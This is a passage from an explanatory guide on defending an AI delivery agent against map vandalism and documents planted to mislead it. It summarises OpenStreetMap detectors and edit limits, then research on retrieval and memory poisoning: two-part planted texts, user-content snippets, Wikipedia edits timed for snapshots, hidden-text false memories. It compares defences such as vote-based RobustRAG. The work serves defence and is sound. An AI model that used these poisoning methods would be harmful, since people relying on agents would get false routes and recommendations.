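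|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSMPatrol | 53.94 | 96.29 | 52.20 | 91.77 |
| OSMWatchman | 77.60 | 70.74 | 57.75 | 32.11 |
| WDVD, designed for Wikidata | 81.52 | 64.79 | 74.88 | 46.98 |
| GloVe+CNN, by OSM mappers | 81.46 | 72.93 | 82.16 | 19.62 |
| Ovid | 80.35 | 83.02 | 69.86 | 70.76 |

OSMPatrol found nearly all the vandalism because it flagged nearly everything. Ovid had the best balance of precision and recall in both tests, but it did noticeably worse on the second. The incidents in that test included spam and forbidden imports, and the vandalism changesets typically contained four edits instead of ten, which gave Ovid less data to analyze.

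Much of Ovid's success comes from information about who made the edits. Using only the user features, it classified 77.6% of the changesets in the main test correctly, compared with 81.4% using all the features. Without the user features, its precision fell to 67.5%. *Introducing OpenStreetMap User Embeddings* (Li and Anderson, 2021) also focuses on users, representing each mapper's editing behaviour as a list of numbers, and reports better results than earlier methods.

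This makes newcomers look suspicious and gives experienced accounts an advantage. Tempelmeier and Demidova argue that keeping a fake account active long enough to fool Ovid would take a lot of effort. That would probably deter a casual vandal, but a rival carrier might think it worthwhile. Tempelmeier and Demidova also assume in their tests that vandals don't try to avoid detection, so the results don't show how well Ovid would catch an edit designed to mislead an AI agent.

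### Why most alarms would be false

Far less than half of all changesets on the real map are vandalism, which greatly reduces the share of alarms that are right. To calculate the effect, a builder first needs Ovid's false alarm rate, the share of ordinary changesets it flags.

Given 100 vandalism changesets and 100 ordinary ones, Ovid would flag 83 of the vandalism changesets. These make up 80.35% of its alarms, so the other 19.65% must be about 20 of the ordinary changesets, which is a false alarm rate of about 20%.

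If v is the share of changesets that are vandalism, the share of alarms that are right is

recall × v / (recall × v + false alarm rate × (1 − v)).

Suppose 1% of 100,000 changesets are vandalism. Ovid would flag 830 of the 1,000 vandalism changesets and about 20,100 of the 99,000 ordinary ones, so only 4% of its roughly 20,900 flags would be correct. A 2018 estimate put vandalism at 0.2% of changesets, and at that rate fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

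Japan had 236,203 changesets in 2025, or about 647 a day. If 1% were vandalism, a reviewer would have to check about 135 alarms a day to find five real cases.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more vandalism through. At a stricter setting, Ovid reached a precision of 97% in the main test while finding 20% of the vandalism. Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that such a setting could block changesets automatically. It would wrongly block only about 0.6% of innocent changesets, but if 1% of all changesets were vandalism, about three-quarters of those blocked would still be innocent.

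A newer detector could be much better than Ovid, but the same calculation applies. If it found 83% of vandalism and 1% of changesets were vandalism, it would have to flag less than about 0.8% of legitimate changesets for most of its alarms to be right.

The builder can make screening easier by checking only the edits that affect the agent's work. A delivery agent doesn't need to check whether a new restaurant is real unless it delivers there. If only a dozen changesets a week affect the roads its vans use, a person can review them all. False alarms also do less harm if the agent keeps the previous value for a while instead of rejecting the edit permanently.

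### When the rules change

The share of flagged edits is a poor measure of how much vandalism a map contains. OSMCha, a review tool for OpenStreetMap, flags changesets that, for example, delete more than 1,000 objects or include a word like "google" or "pokemon" in the comment. It also flags users with fewer than five edits or fewer than five days of mapping.

Seto found that OSMCha flagged 40.7% of Japanese changesets in 2022 and 2023, but 28.8% in 2025. Seto attributes most of the fall to changes in the tool's rules. Between 2023 and 2025, flags for invalid changes to tags fell from 11,148 to zero, and flags for altering the shape of major roads fell from 10,836 to zero, while flags for users whom moderators had blocked several times rose from 177 to 3,710.

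A delivery agent that relied on the major-road flag would have lost it even though the agent's own software had not changed. The builder can catch such a loss by keeping a fixed set of old good and bad edits and running the detector on them after every update.

OSMCha also flags a lot of useful work. After the 2024 Noto earthquake, it flagged 13,633 changesets over two months and left 16,341 unflagged. More than 7,000 of the flags were for new mappers, many of whom had probably joined to help. An agent that rejected every flagged changeset would have lost almost half of this mapping when it was most needed.

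### The 2023 attacks and the edit limit

On 20 October 2023, members of OpenStreetMap's Israeli community reported vandalism that eventually led to a limit on edits, according to *What happens when VGI is threatened* (2025; VGI is volunteered geographic information). The next day, one new user uploaded 99 changesets in three hours, affecting 216,722 nodes, 426 ways and 288 relations, according to zstadler in *Limit number of edits per user and day* (2023). The user had changed many of the objects several times, which made the damage harder to undo. By the end of November, zstadler had spent more than three weeks reverting the vandalism (comment in *Add the ability to rate limit edits*, 2023).

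Mappers had discussed a daily limit on each user's edits before the attacks. In August, Konieczny (2023) suggested in *Limit number of edits per user and day* that experienced users be exempt, because people who revert vandalism also make a lot of edits.

OpenStreetMap introduced a limit of 1,000 edits an hour for new users on their first day, which rises to 100,000 an hour over the first week. This limit would have held the user who changed more than 216,000 nodes in three hours to about 3,000 edits.

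But the limit also affected legitimate users. Humanitarian organisations hold mapathons, where newcomers trace buildings from aerial images. A square building requires five edits, one for each corner and one for the outline, so a new user reaches the limit after about 200 buildings.

HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* estimated whom the limit would have affected if it had applied from 1 January to 22 October 2023. Some users belong to more than one group in the table.

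| Group | Users over the limit | Changesets over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All new users | 3,304 | 58,193 |
| Humanitarian mappers | 1,904 | 9,462 |
| Users blocked for vandalism | 294 | not reported |
| Accounts since deleted | 134 | 39,978 |

Only 9% of the users affected by the limit had been blocked for vandalism, while 58% were humanitarian mappers. The limit looks much better when counting changesets, because 69% of the affected changesets came from deleted accounts. Some of these accounts probably belonged to vandals, but the public list doesn't say why an account was deleted. Another 601 users whom moderators had blocked would have stayed under the limit. HeiGIT notes that the limit was meant to reduce the damage from mass edits, not to catch every vandal.

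HeiGIT recommended raising the limit to 2,000 or 2,500 edits an hour. A limit of 2,000 would have affected 312 humanitarian mappers instead of 1,904, and still stopped a high proportion of the changesets from deleted accounts. Quest (2023), in *Add the ability to rate limit edits*, suggested not counting new nodes without tags, because the vandals were mostly changing existing objects. Under that rule, a square building would count as one edit instead of five.

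No limit of this kind would protect Mill Bridge, because deleting its closure tag takes a single edit. A vandal with many accounts can also do a lot of damage while keeping each one within the limit.

### Waiting before using an edit

The agent's builder can't limit how people edit the map, but can delay the agent's use of their edits. Holding each new edit for a day gives other mappers time to revert vandalism before it affects a route.

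Mappers usually fix vandalism within minutes or hours, according to Geography Realm's *Efforts to Combat Map Vandalism in OpenStreetMap Data*. Older figures show slower repairs. Of 51 vandalism cases that led to user blocks between 2009 and 2012, mappers reverted 63% within 24 hours and 76.5% within 48 hours, and the slowest repair took 29 days. In the Pokémon Go cases, 16.5% of the vandalised features remained on the map for more than a week.

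Suppose 10 of 1,000 edits are vandalism, and mappers revert the vandalism as quickly as in the 51 cases. Without a hold, the agent could use all 10 bad edits. About four would get through a one-day hold, and two or three would get through a two-day hold. The second day adds much less protection than the first, but it delays the 990 good edits by another day.

The benefit of a hold depends on how closely mappers watch the area. If they revert vandalism at a constant rate, after 12 hours on average, about 14% of it will survive a one-day hold. If they take ten days on average, about 90% will. All these figures describe vandalism that somebody noticed, so they overstate how much a hold would catch.

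A builder can't get the same protection by using yesterday's copy of the map. Suppose a vandal deletes the closure tag on Monday at 23:00 and a mapper restores it on Tuesday at 09:00. A copy made an hour after the deletion, at midnight, contains the vandalism. An agent that uses this copy throughout Tuesday will treat the bridge as open all day, even after the mapper's repair. The software has to find the edits that mappers have since reverted and leave them out.

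A day's delay works for new roads and changes to a road's shape. New roads often take weeks to appear on the map anyway, and a van can still use the old route in the meantime.

A one-day hold doesn't suit emergency closures. If a flood damages Mill Bridge and a mapper adds the closure within an hour, the agent would keep sending vans there until the next morning. The agent should therefore apply new closures immediately and hold only edits that remove a closure. If the rival carrier deletes the tag, mappers then have a day to restore it. If the bridge has reopened, the vans take an unnecessary detour for one more day. A false closure can also cause harm, as on the A9 in Scotland, so a closure that would divert many vans may be worth checking by telephone.

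An edit that undoes a recent change should also take effect at once, unless it removes a closure. Suppose someone adds an invented road on Monday morning, the hold ends on Tuesday morning, and a mapper deletes the road on Wednesday morning. If the agent holds the deletion for another day, it will use the false road for two days instead of one.

The same approach can work for a wiki that keeps its old versions, if people read the new edits during the hold. In a company folder that only the agent reads, waiting a day does not help, because nobody will have removed a false notice.

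## Limiting the harm from documents planted to mislead

If a vandal deletes the closure tag on Mill Bridge, other mappers may notice, because every user of the map relies on that entry. Someone who plants a document doesn't have to change the true entry. The rival carrier can't edit the council's closure notice, but it can publish its own page saying that the bridge is open and wait for the delivery agent to find it. If only AI systems read the page, nobody may ever complain about it.

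### What a planted document has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) argues that such an attack works only if the retriever selects the planted document and the document leads the reader to the false answer. These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no false answer, while a convincing false notice may share too few words with the question to reach the top results. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted text two parts, one for each condition.

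They tested the design on 100 questions from each of three collections, the smallest of which held 2,681,468 genuine texts. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts. The retriever returned the top five results. The table shows the results for the smallest collection, with Google's PaLM 2 as the reader.

| Planted texts | Share of the top five that were planted | Reader gave the attacker's answer |
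|---|---|---|
| Only resemble the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only support the false answer | 48% | 69% |
| Do both | 96% | 97% |

A large collection gave little protection, because only the highest-scoring texts reach the reader model. Across three collections and eight reader models, the attack succeeded for 88–99% of questions, even though the attacker knew nothing about the retriever and could not query the reader model.

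But the model rarely had a true text to compare with the planted ones, because the planted texts could fill all five places in the retrieved results. When the retriever returned more than five texts, the attack succeeded less often. The eight models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also far behind current ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports more success than earlier attacks.

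### Newer agents and fake products

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on shopping questions. The agents could search 72,039 real web pages, plus 770 pages the researchers had added to promote brands that don't exist. In the simplest version, these added pages just asserted that a brand was good. The second version put the claim in something like a buying guide or a review, and the third added ratings, certificates and customer feedback that seemed to confirm it.

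The table shows how often agents that came across a fake brand recommended it, even weakly. The second number in each pair is for agents prompted to be careful about planted content.

| Agent | Bare claim | Inside a guide or review | With fake evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% / 17.2% | 38.6% / 19.6% | 51.6% / 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% / 33.3% | 47.6% / 49.2% | 46.8% / 42.9% |
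| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% / 10.9% | 32.3% / 24.2% | 35.9% / 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% / 54.7% | 63.8% / 51.7% | 65.1% / 46.8% |

Fake evidence made Claude Opus 4.8 much easier to fool but barely affected Kimi-K3. On average, the ten agents became worse at recognising unreliable evidence as it grew more elaborate. Without the warning, their average score for recognising it fell from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2.

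These rates may overstate the danger for Mill Bridge, because an invented brand has no genuine pages to contradict the false ones, whereas a false page about the bridge competes with the council's notice. The two models that Bi and colleagues compared recommended fewer fake brands when they could run their own searches repeatedly than when they received one fixed set of pages. But *FORGE* (2026) describes how a planted document that an agent reads early can change what it searches for next, and so lead it to more planted documents.

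### Adding text to pages that agents already read

An attacker may be able to mislead agents by adding content to a page they already retrieve, without creating a new one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, which run many web searches and then write a report. Sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The agents also kept retrieving the same few pages for differently worded questions, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

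Zhang and colleagues used software to alter live search results, so they posted nothing false online. The software added about 13 words to the snippet from one popular page, promoting a fictitious item such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. The altered snippet reached the agents in 57–76% of runs, depending on the agent. In those runs, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the fictitious item.

Longer pages diluted the planted text but did not make it harmless. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 30–53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread still mentioned the planted item. The effect also varied by subject, with agents repeating claims about a fake roadside assistance service far more readily than claims about a fake cryptocurrency.

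GPT-4o-mini wrote all these reports, and a stronger model might be harder to mislead. Testing commercial agents would have required publishing false text, so the researchers counted the agents' citations instead. Sites with user-written content received 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's.

### False edits timed for a snapshot

A copy of Wikipedia can preserve a false edit that someone has since reverted. Wikipedia forbids software from crawling the live site, so anyone who needs the whole encyclopedia downloads a public snapshot, a complete copy made on a schedule.

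Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could have timed a false edit to get into a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. Snapshots were made on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each took nearly a day, but the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a particular article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of past reverts came more than an hour after the edit they undid, so false text might have lasted long enough to be copied.

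Carlini and colleagues estimated from these figures that well-timed edits could have put false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they told Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about the problem before publishing. Their estimate ignores bans and limits on rapid editing, which would lower the figure. But it also allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a single article could keep trying.

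The study was about training data, but a retrieval corpus built from the same snapshot would contain the same false text. Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove a false edit, there is roughly a 10% chance (2.5/24) that it is in place when the article is copied. The second is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. About 90% of reverts happen within a day and 50% within five minutes, so a one-day hold would leave about a fifth as much false text as a five-minute one. As with map edits, neither remedy helps much with articles that few people watch.

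### False facts that enter an agent's memory

An agent can also copy a false statement into its own memory, where it stays after the original page is gone. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, in which a paragraph hidden from human visitors presents ABC Travel Support as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant doesn't distinguish hidden text from visible text, so it saves the claim as a fact. A month later, the airline cancels the user's flight, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

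A false memory, like the stored prompt injections described earlier, outlasts the session in which the agent read it. The security analyst David Kasabji explains in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that it can influence a conversation weeks later, without the attacker taking part.

In MINJA, an experiment presented at a 2025 conference, the attacker used the agent like any other customer and planted false records in its memory through a series of ordinary-looking requests, without needing a web page. TechRadar reports that more than 95% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and that more than 70% of the attacks then produced the intended result. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. According to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, MINJA's conditions were idealised and nobody knows how well such attacks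 work in realistic settings.

### Demonstrations and attacks in use

All the results above come from experiments, calculations or invented scenarios. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation demonstrated this kind of attack on public chatbots by spreading made-up reviews and rankings of a nonexistent fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, on the live web. Bi and colleagues recount that several chatbots then named it among their top choices.

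After a draft of the paper by Zhang and colleagues became public, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements also reported that people were already posting there to influence AI answers, and they changed how they moderate it. Their report doesn't show whether any of the posts influenced an answer. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached the agent 99 times, and the agent's reports on 46 of the questions (10%) mentioned the nonexistent compound.

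The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and its effect on chatbots is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about 33% of the time when asked about them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network when reliable sources had published little on the subject. The two studies used different questions, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, an agent is most at risk on obscure subjects, such as the status of a small bridge.

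A false answer doesn't prove that someone planted a document to mislead. When Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, the source was an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

### Why dates and numbers are easy to fake

Some of the rules that help with stale entries also help an attacker. If an agent always believes the newest document, an attacker can mislead it by adding a newer one. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRA-RAG* that the single-document attack mentioned earlier exploits this rule by describing the true answer as outdated and presenting a false one as the latest. If the agent's memory also overwrites old values, the planted text can erase the true notice from memory.

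Checking for forged dates solves only part of the problem. The agent's software can record when each document arrived and reject any dated later than its arrival. But the rival carrier can still publish a false notice with the correct date. The builder therefore also needs a rule about which sources may replace which documents. For example, only the council could end a closure it had announced, even if other documents were more recent.

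If an agent believes whatever most documents say, one person can also mislead it by writing several documents. Grouping near-identical pages, as described earlier, catches simple copies but can miss reworded ones. Counting identifiable sources, such as the council, the bus company and the agent's own drivers, is safer than counting pages, because an attacker then has to compromise several organisations.

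### Controlling who can write, and checking where text came from

The most direct defence is to limit who can supply each kind of fact. Zhang and colleagues tried a broad version, blocking eight sites with user-written content. The agent then retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. For the delivery agent, the lost accounts could include the first report of a collapsed bridge.

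Blocking only unfamiliar websites restricts the agent less than blocking all websites, but it also protects less. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that it gives no protection against someone who edits a page the agent already trusts. Neither block stops an employee with access to the company's folder from planting a misleading document there.

A familiar web address is weak evidence of provenance, because the owner may let it lapse and somebody else can buy it. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend recording a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Software can then reject any file that no longer matches, but this would also reject a lot of good material, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Of 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original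 hashes. Hashes suit documents that should never change, such as last year's inspection report. They would be useless for the council's list of closures, which needs to be updated.

For agent memory, Forcepoint proposes storing each statement with its source, the type of source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. A company or contact that the agent has never seen before raises the score, as does wording meant to set the agent's future behaviour. If a new statement contradicts an old one, the agent asks the user before saving it, which takes up the user's time. This check also needs an earlier statement to compare with, so if the agent has no travel provider on record, a statement naming ABC Travel Support as the provider would not trigger it.

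### Filters and warnings

Some early attacks on retrievers used strings of odd characters, which have high perplexity, meaning that a language model rates them as very improbable. Zou and colleagues found that neither a perplexity filter nor paraphrasing was enough to stop their more natural attack texts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, snippets with planted text had slightly lower perplexity than 300 genuine snippets of the same length, so a filter would have removed real people's posts first. Checking the finished reports didn't work either, because a report with one false recommendation was otherwise almost the same as a clean one.

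A language model could judge each retrieved snippet instead. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would add 33–61% to the number of model calls, or 7–11% if it covered only sites with user-written content, but they didn't measure how many planted texts it would catch. Tan and colleagues note that filters relying on what the model learned in training do poorly on subjects the training barely covered. This week's status of Mill Bridge is one such subject, because it is newer than the training data.

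Warning the agent in its prompt is easy to try, but the results vary widely. In the test by Bi and colleagues, a warning cut Kimi-K3's errors on bare claims by more than two-thirds but did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, it added 1.8 searches or page visits per question and increased token use by about 25%. It also made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful.

The warning also made agents check more often. The share of cases in which an agent looked up a fake brand and found new evidence from a genuine source rose from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for all three kinds of planted page, yet agents recommended the fake brand in 28.6% of cases with bare claims and 38.6% with fake evidence, so their recommendations must depend on more than how often they check. Turning on step-by-step reasoning helped both models that the researchers tried. Without a warning, it reduced Qwen3.8-27B's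 rate of bad recommendations from 50.3% to 34.2%.

### Giving each document one vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that limits how much any one document can affect the final answer, without trying to identify the planted one. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the software then combines the answers. A planted document can completely control the answer drawn from it but has no effect on how the model reads the other documents.

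Suppose the delivery agent retrieves ten documents about Mill Bridge. Eight lead to the answer "closed" and two to "open". In the worst case, an attacker replaces documents that lead to "closed" with ones that lead to "open".

| Documents replaced | Votes for "closed" | Votes for "open" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each replacement can take one vote from "closed" and add one to "open", so the margin falls by at most two. If the vote is 8 to 2 for "closed", two replacements can't change the result, but three can force a tie. In general, a result is safe from r replacements if its margin is greater than 2r, however cleverly the attacker writes, because no document has more than one vote. The same limit applies to replacements already made, so if the agent sees a vote of 8 to 2 and at most two of the documents are replacements,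 the original ten also favoured "closed".

New documents usually push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, so the attacker can't choose which to remove. Suppose the top ten contain eight documents supporting "closed" and two supporting "open", and an attacker plants three more supporting "open". The vote ties at 5 to 5 if these displace three "closed" documents, but "closed" still wins 7 to 3 if they displace both "open" documents and one "closed" one. RobustRAG's guarantee for this kind of attack therefore holds only if the winning answer's lead among the remaining genuine documents is larger than the number of planted ones.

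Voting is simple when the possible answers are fixed. For free text, one version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the rest, without the documents. With the default settings and ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. If only one document is planted, a false name that appears in no other answer is discarded. A second version has the model read each document separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, so no document can add more than 1 to any word's total.

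The table shows scores for Llama 2 7B with ten Google results per question. Every task except multiple choice uses the keyword version of RobustRAG. The last column is the score RobustRAG is guaranteed to reach whatever a single planted document contains.

| Task | Ordinary retrieval, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
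| Short answers, recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, general knowledge | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG barely lowered accuracy on short questions but scored nearly ten points lower on biographies, because reducing an answer to keywords discards much of its content. With the Mistral 7B model, it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

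The guarantee covers 34% of questions, but an attack may still fail on the other 66%. When Xiang and colleagues planted one false document per news question, ordinary retrieval gave the attacker's answer 76% of the time, compared with 11% for RobustRAG. Those results apply only to the attacks tested, whereas the guarantee also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Later methods

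*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them to choose documents. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the contradictory pairs. The software then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those documents to the reader in full. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. In the Mill Bridge example, the reader would receive the eight documents that say "closed".

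The quality of long answers drops much less because the reader gets whole documents instead of keywords. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores with ten documents, first without an attack and then with a prompt injection in either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked document.

| Method | News questions: no attack / top / bottom | Biographies: no attack / top / bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77 / 49 / 64 | 81.0 / 65.6 / 9.8 |
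| RobustRAG | 71 / 68 / 70 | 61.2 / 60.4 / 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 80.1 / 77.9 / 79.0 |

The guarantee has more conditions than RobustRAG's. It holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the comparing model is wrong no more than a set share of the time, and it is strong only when there are many documents. The method also assumes that planted documents will contradict genuine ones. That assumption fits a question about whether a bridge is open better than a request for restaurant recommendations, because honest reviewers also name different restaurants.

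Shen and colleagues trust high-ranked documents more because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. But an attacker who adds a comment to a popular page inherits that page's rank. Their version for larger collections is vulnerable to this because it draws 20 small samples from 50 documents and favours those near the top, so the first document appears in about a fifth of the samples. When that document contained the attack, Mistral 7B scored 57.5 on biographies with this method, compared with 67.9 for ordinary retrieval.

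PRA-RAG, a method from Tan and colleagues, avoids the separate model calls by working with embeddings. It forms every combination of a few retrieved texts, looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations, and passes the reader model a weighted average from the centre of that cluster. This works only if more than half of the combinations contain no planted text. For example, ten texts make 45 pairs. If two of the texts are planted, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are planted, only 21 are clean, which is less than half. In one test with 20% of the retrieved texts planted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also relies on a geometric consensus.

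PRA-RAG guarantees a limit on how far planted texts can move the average embedding, which is weaker than a guarantee about the answer. Yadav found that contradictory statements can have very similar embeddings, so a small movement could still change the answer from "open" to "closed".

### What the guarantee does not cover

No voting method can help when the attacker wrote most of the documents. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten documents were planted, the same number that Zou and colleagues planted for each question. Five false pages about a famous bridge might be outnumbered by hundreds of true ones. But if only four pages mention Mill Bridge and the rival carrier wrote three of them, the vote will reliably give the wrong answer.

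Genuine documents can also be wrong. If eight old pages list the bridge as open and two new notices report the closure, the vote is 8 to 2 for "open", and the guarantee applies to a stale answer. The software should remove superseded documents before the vote, but an attacker may then try to get true documents removed by calling them outdated. This is another reason to let only authorised sources replace an entry.

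Each passage gets one vote, and software often cuts a long page into several passages. If three of the ten passages come from the same planted page, its author gets three votes. The builder can prevent this by allowing one vote per source. Retrieving more documents also helps, as long as the extra ones are relevant and independent. A document that doesn't answer the question adds nothing to the margin.

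RobustRAG's guarantee applies to one question and one set of documents. It may not hold for an agent that plans its own searches, because a document planted in the first round may influence what the agent retrieves in the second. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and protecting each separately, but they tested only simple questions. The guarantee also covers only the final answer, so the model that reads each document should have no tools. If it can send messages or run software, a planted instruction could cause harm before any vote takes place.

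A builder can measure how well an agent is protected by adding false notices to a private copy of its corpus. The test starts with one notice that Mill Bridge is open, then adds a second and a third in different words, and records how many it takes to change the planned route. It should be run on both a well-documented bridge and an obscure one. If two notices are enough to send a van to Mill Bridge, anyone who can add two documents to the real corpus can do the same.

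## Deciding whether to act on an entry, check it or stop

Even after screening edits and limiting planted documents, the delivery agent can't be certain that Mill Bridge is open. It might estimate a 5% chance that the bridge is closed although the map shows it as open. The agent can send the van over the bridge, send it by the detour, or check first.

### When a two-minute check is worth it

Suppose a van that finds the bridge closed loses 90 minutes in total. Taking the detour from the start costs 12 minutes, and a reliable phone call takes 2. If p is the chance that the bridge is closed, the expected costs in minutes are:

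- **Drive on:** 90p
- **Check first:** 2 + 12p, because the van needs the detour only if the bridge turns out to be closed
- **Detour:** 12

Checking is better than driving on when 2 + 12p is less than 90p, or when p is above 2/78 (about 2.6%). It is better than the detour when 2 + 12p is less than 12, or when p is below 10/12 (about 83%).

| Chance of closure | Drive on | Check first | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
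| 1% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.6 | 12 |
| 50% | 45 | 8 | 12 |
| 90% | 81 | 12.8 | 12 |

The range between the two thresholds is so wide that a rough estimate of p is usually enough. If the agent can't tell whether p is 1% or 10%, it should check. Checking wastes about 1.2 minutes on average if p is 1%, while skipping the check loses about 5.8 minutes if p is 10%.

In general, if a check takes c minutes, the detour d and a wasted trip L, checking is the best choice when p is between c/(L − d) and 1 − c/d. A slower check narrows this range from both ends. In this example, the range disappears when a check takes 10.4 minutes. If a check takes longer than that, the agent should drive on when p is below 12/90, or about 13%, and otherwise take the detour.

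### When a mistake could kill

Suppose the company values a minute of a van's time at $1 and a death at $10 million, and that one in every 1,000 trips to a closed bridge ends in a death. That adds $10,000, or 10,000 minutes, to the expected cost of such a trip, so L rises from 90 to 10,090. Checking is then better than driving on when p is above 2/10,078, or about 0.02%.

The upper threshold stays at 83% if the check never misses a closure. But the person who answers the phone may not have heard about a closure yet. If the check misses one closure in 20, and never reports an open bridge as closed, the cost of checking becomes

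2 + p × (0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 10,090),

or about 2 + 516p. This is more than the detour's 12 minutes once p exceeds 1.9%.

| What is at stake, and how good the check is | Check rather than drive on above | Take the detour rather than check above |
|---|---|---|
| Time only, perfect check | 2.6% | 83% |
| Time only, misses 1 closure in 20 | 2.7% | 63% |
| Possible death, perfect check | 0.02% | 83% |
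| Possible death, misses 1 closure in 20 | 0.02% | 1.9% |

If p is 5% and only time is at stake, a phone call is enough. If a closure could kill someone, the agent should take the detour unless it can get a second check of a different kind.

Sometimes the detour is uncertain too. Suppose a flood leaves a 30% chance that Mill Bridge is closed and a 10% chance that the bridge on the detour is closed, and nobody answers the phone. Delivering tomorrow would be as bad for the company as losing 300 minutes. With possible deaths included, the expected loss is about 3,027 minutes for Mill Bridge and about 1,021 for the detour, so the agent should stop and keep the parcel at the depot. If only time were at stake, the detour would be the best choice, with an expected loss of 21 minutes.

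A builder who doesn't want to put a price on a death can set a maximum risk per trip instead. If the limit is one death in 10 million trips, and one trip in 1,000 to a closed bridge is fatal, the van may cross only when p is below one in 10,000.

These calculations assume that an agent meets a closed bridge by chance. A rival carrier that falsifies an entry will choose the bridge where a mistake does the most harm, so the map's average error rate is a poor estimate of p for that bridge. Before an action that could do serious harm, the agent should check the entry against a source that the attacker can't edit, even when p looks very low.

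### Accidents at closed and damaged bridges

Philip Paxson's death at the collapsed bridge in Hickory is an example of this kind of mistake, although its causes are disputed. According to Schoenbaum, the state troopers who found his body said there were no barriers or warning signs along the washed-out road. The State Patrol also said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge, and that the original developer's company had dissolved.

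Paxson's family sued Google and several companies they say were responsible for the bridge and adjacent land. The family's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, names the case as *A. Paxson v. Google, LLC, Tarde, LLC, et al.* in *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners, After Motorist Misguided* (2023). Schoenbaum reports that the court filing includes a November 2020 email in which Google confirmed it had received a resident's report and was reviewing it. The family alleges that Google Maps chose the route and that Google ignored this and other warnings. No court had ruled on these claims when these reports appeared in September 2023. Google told WCNC Charlotte (2023), a local television station, that it was reviewing the lawsuit.

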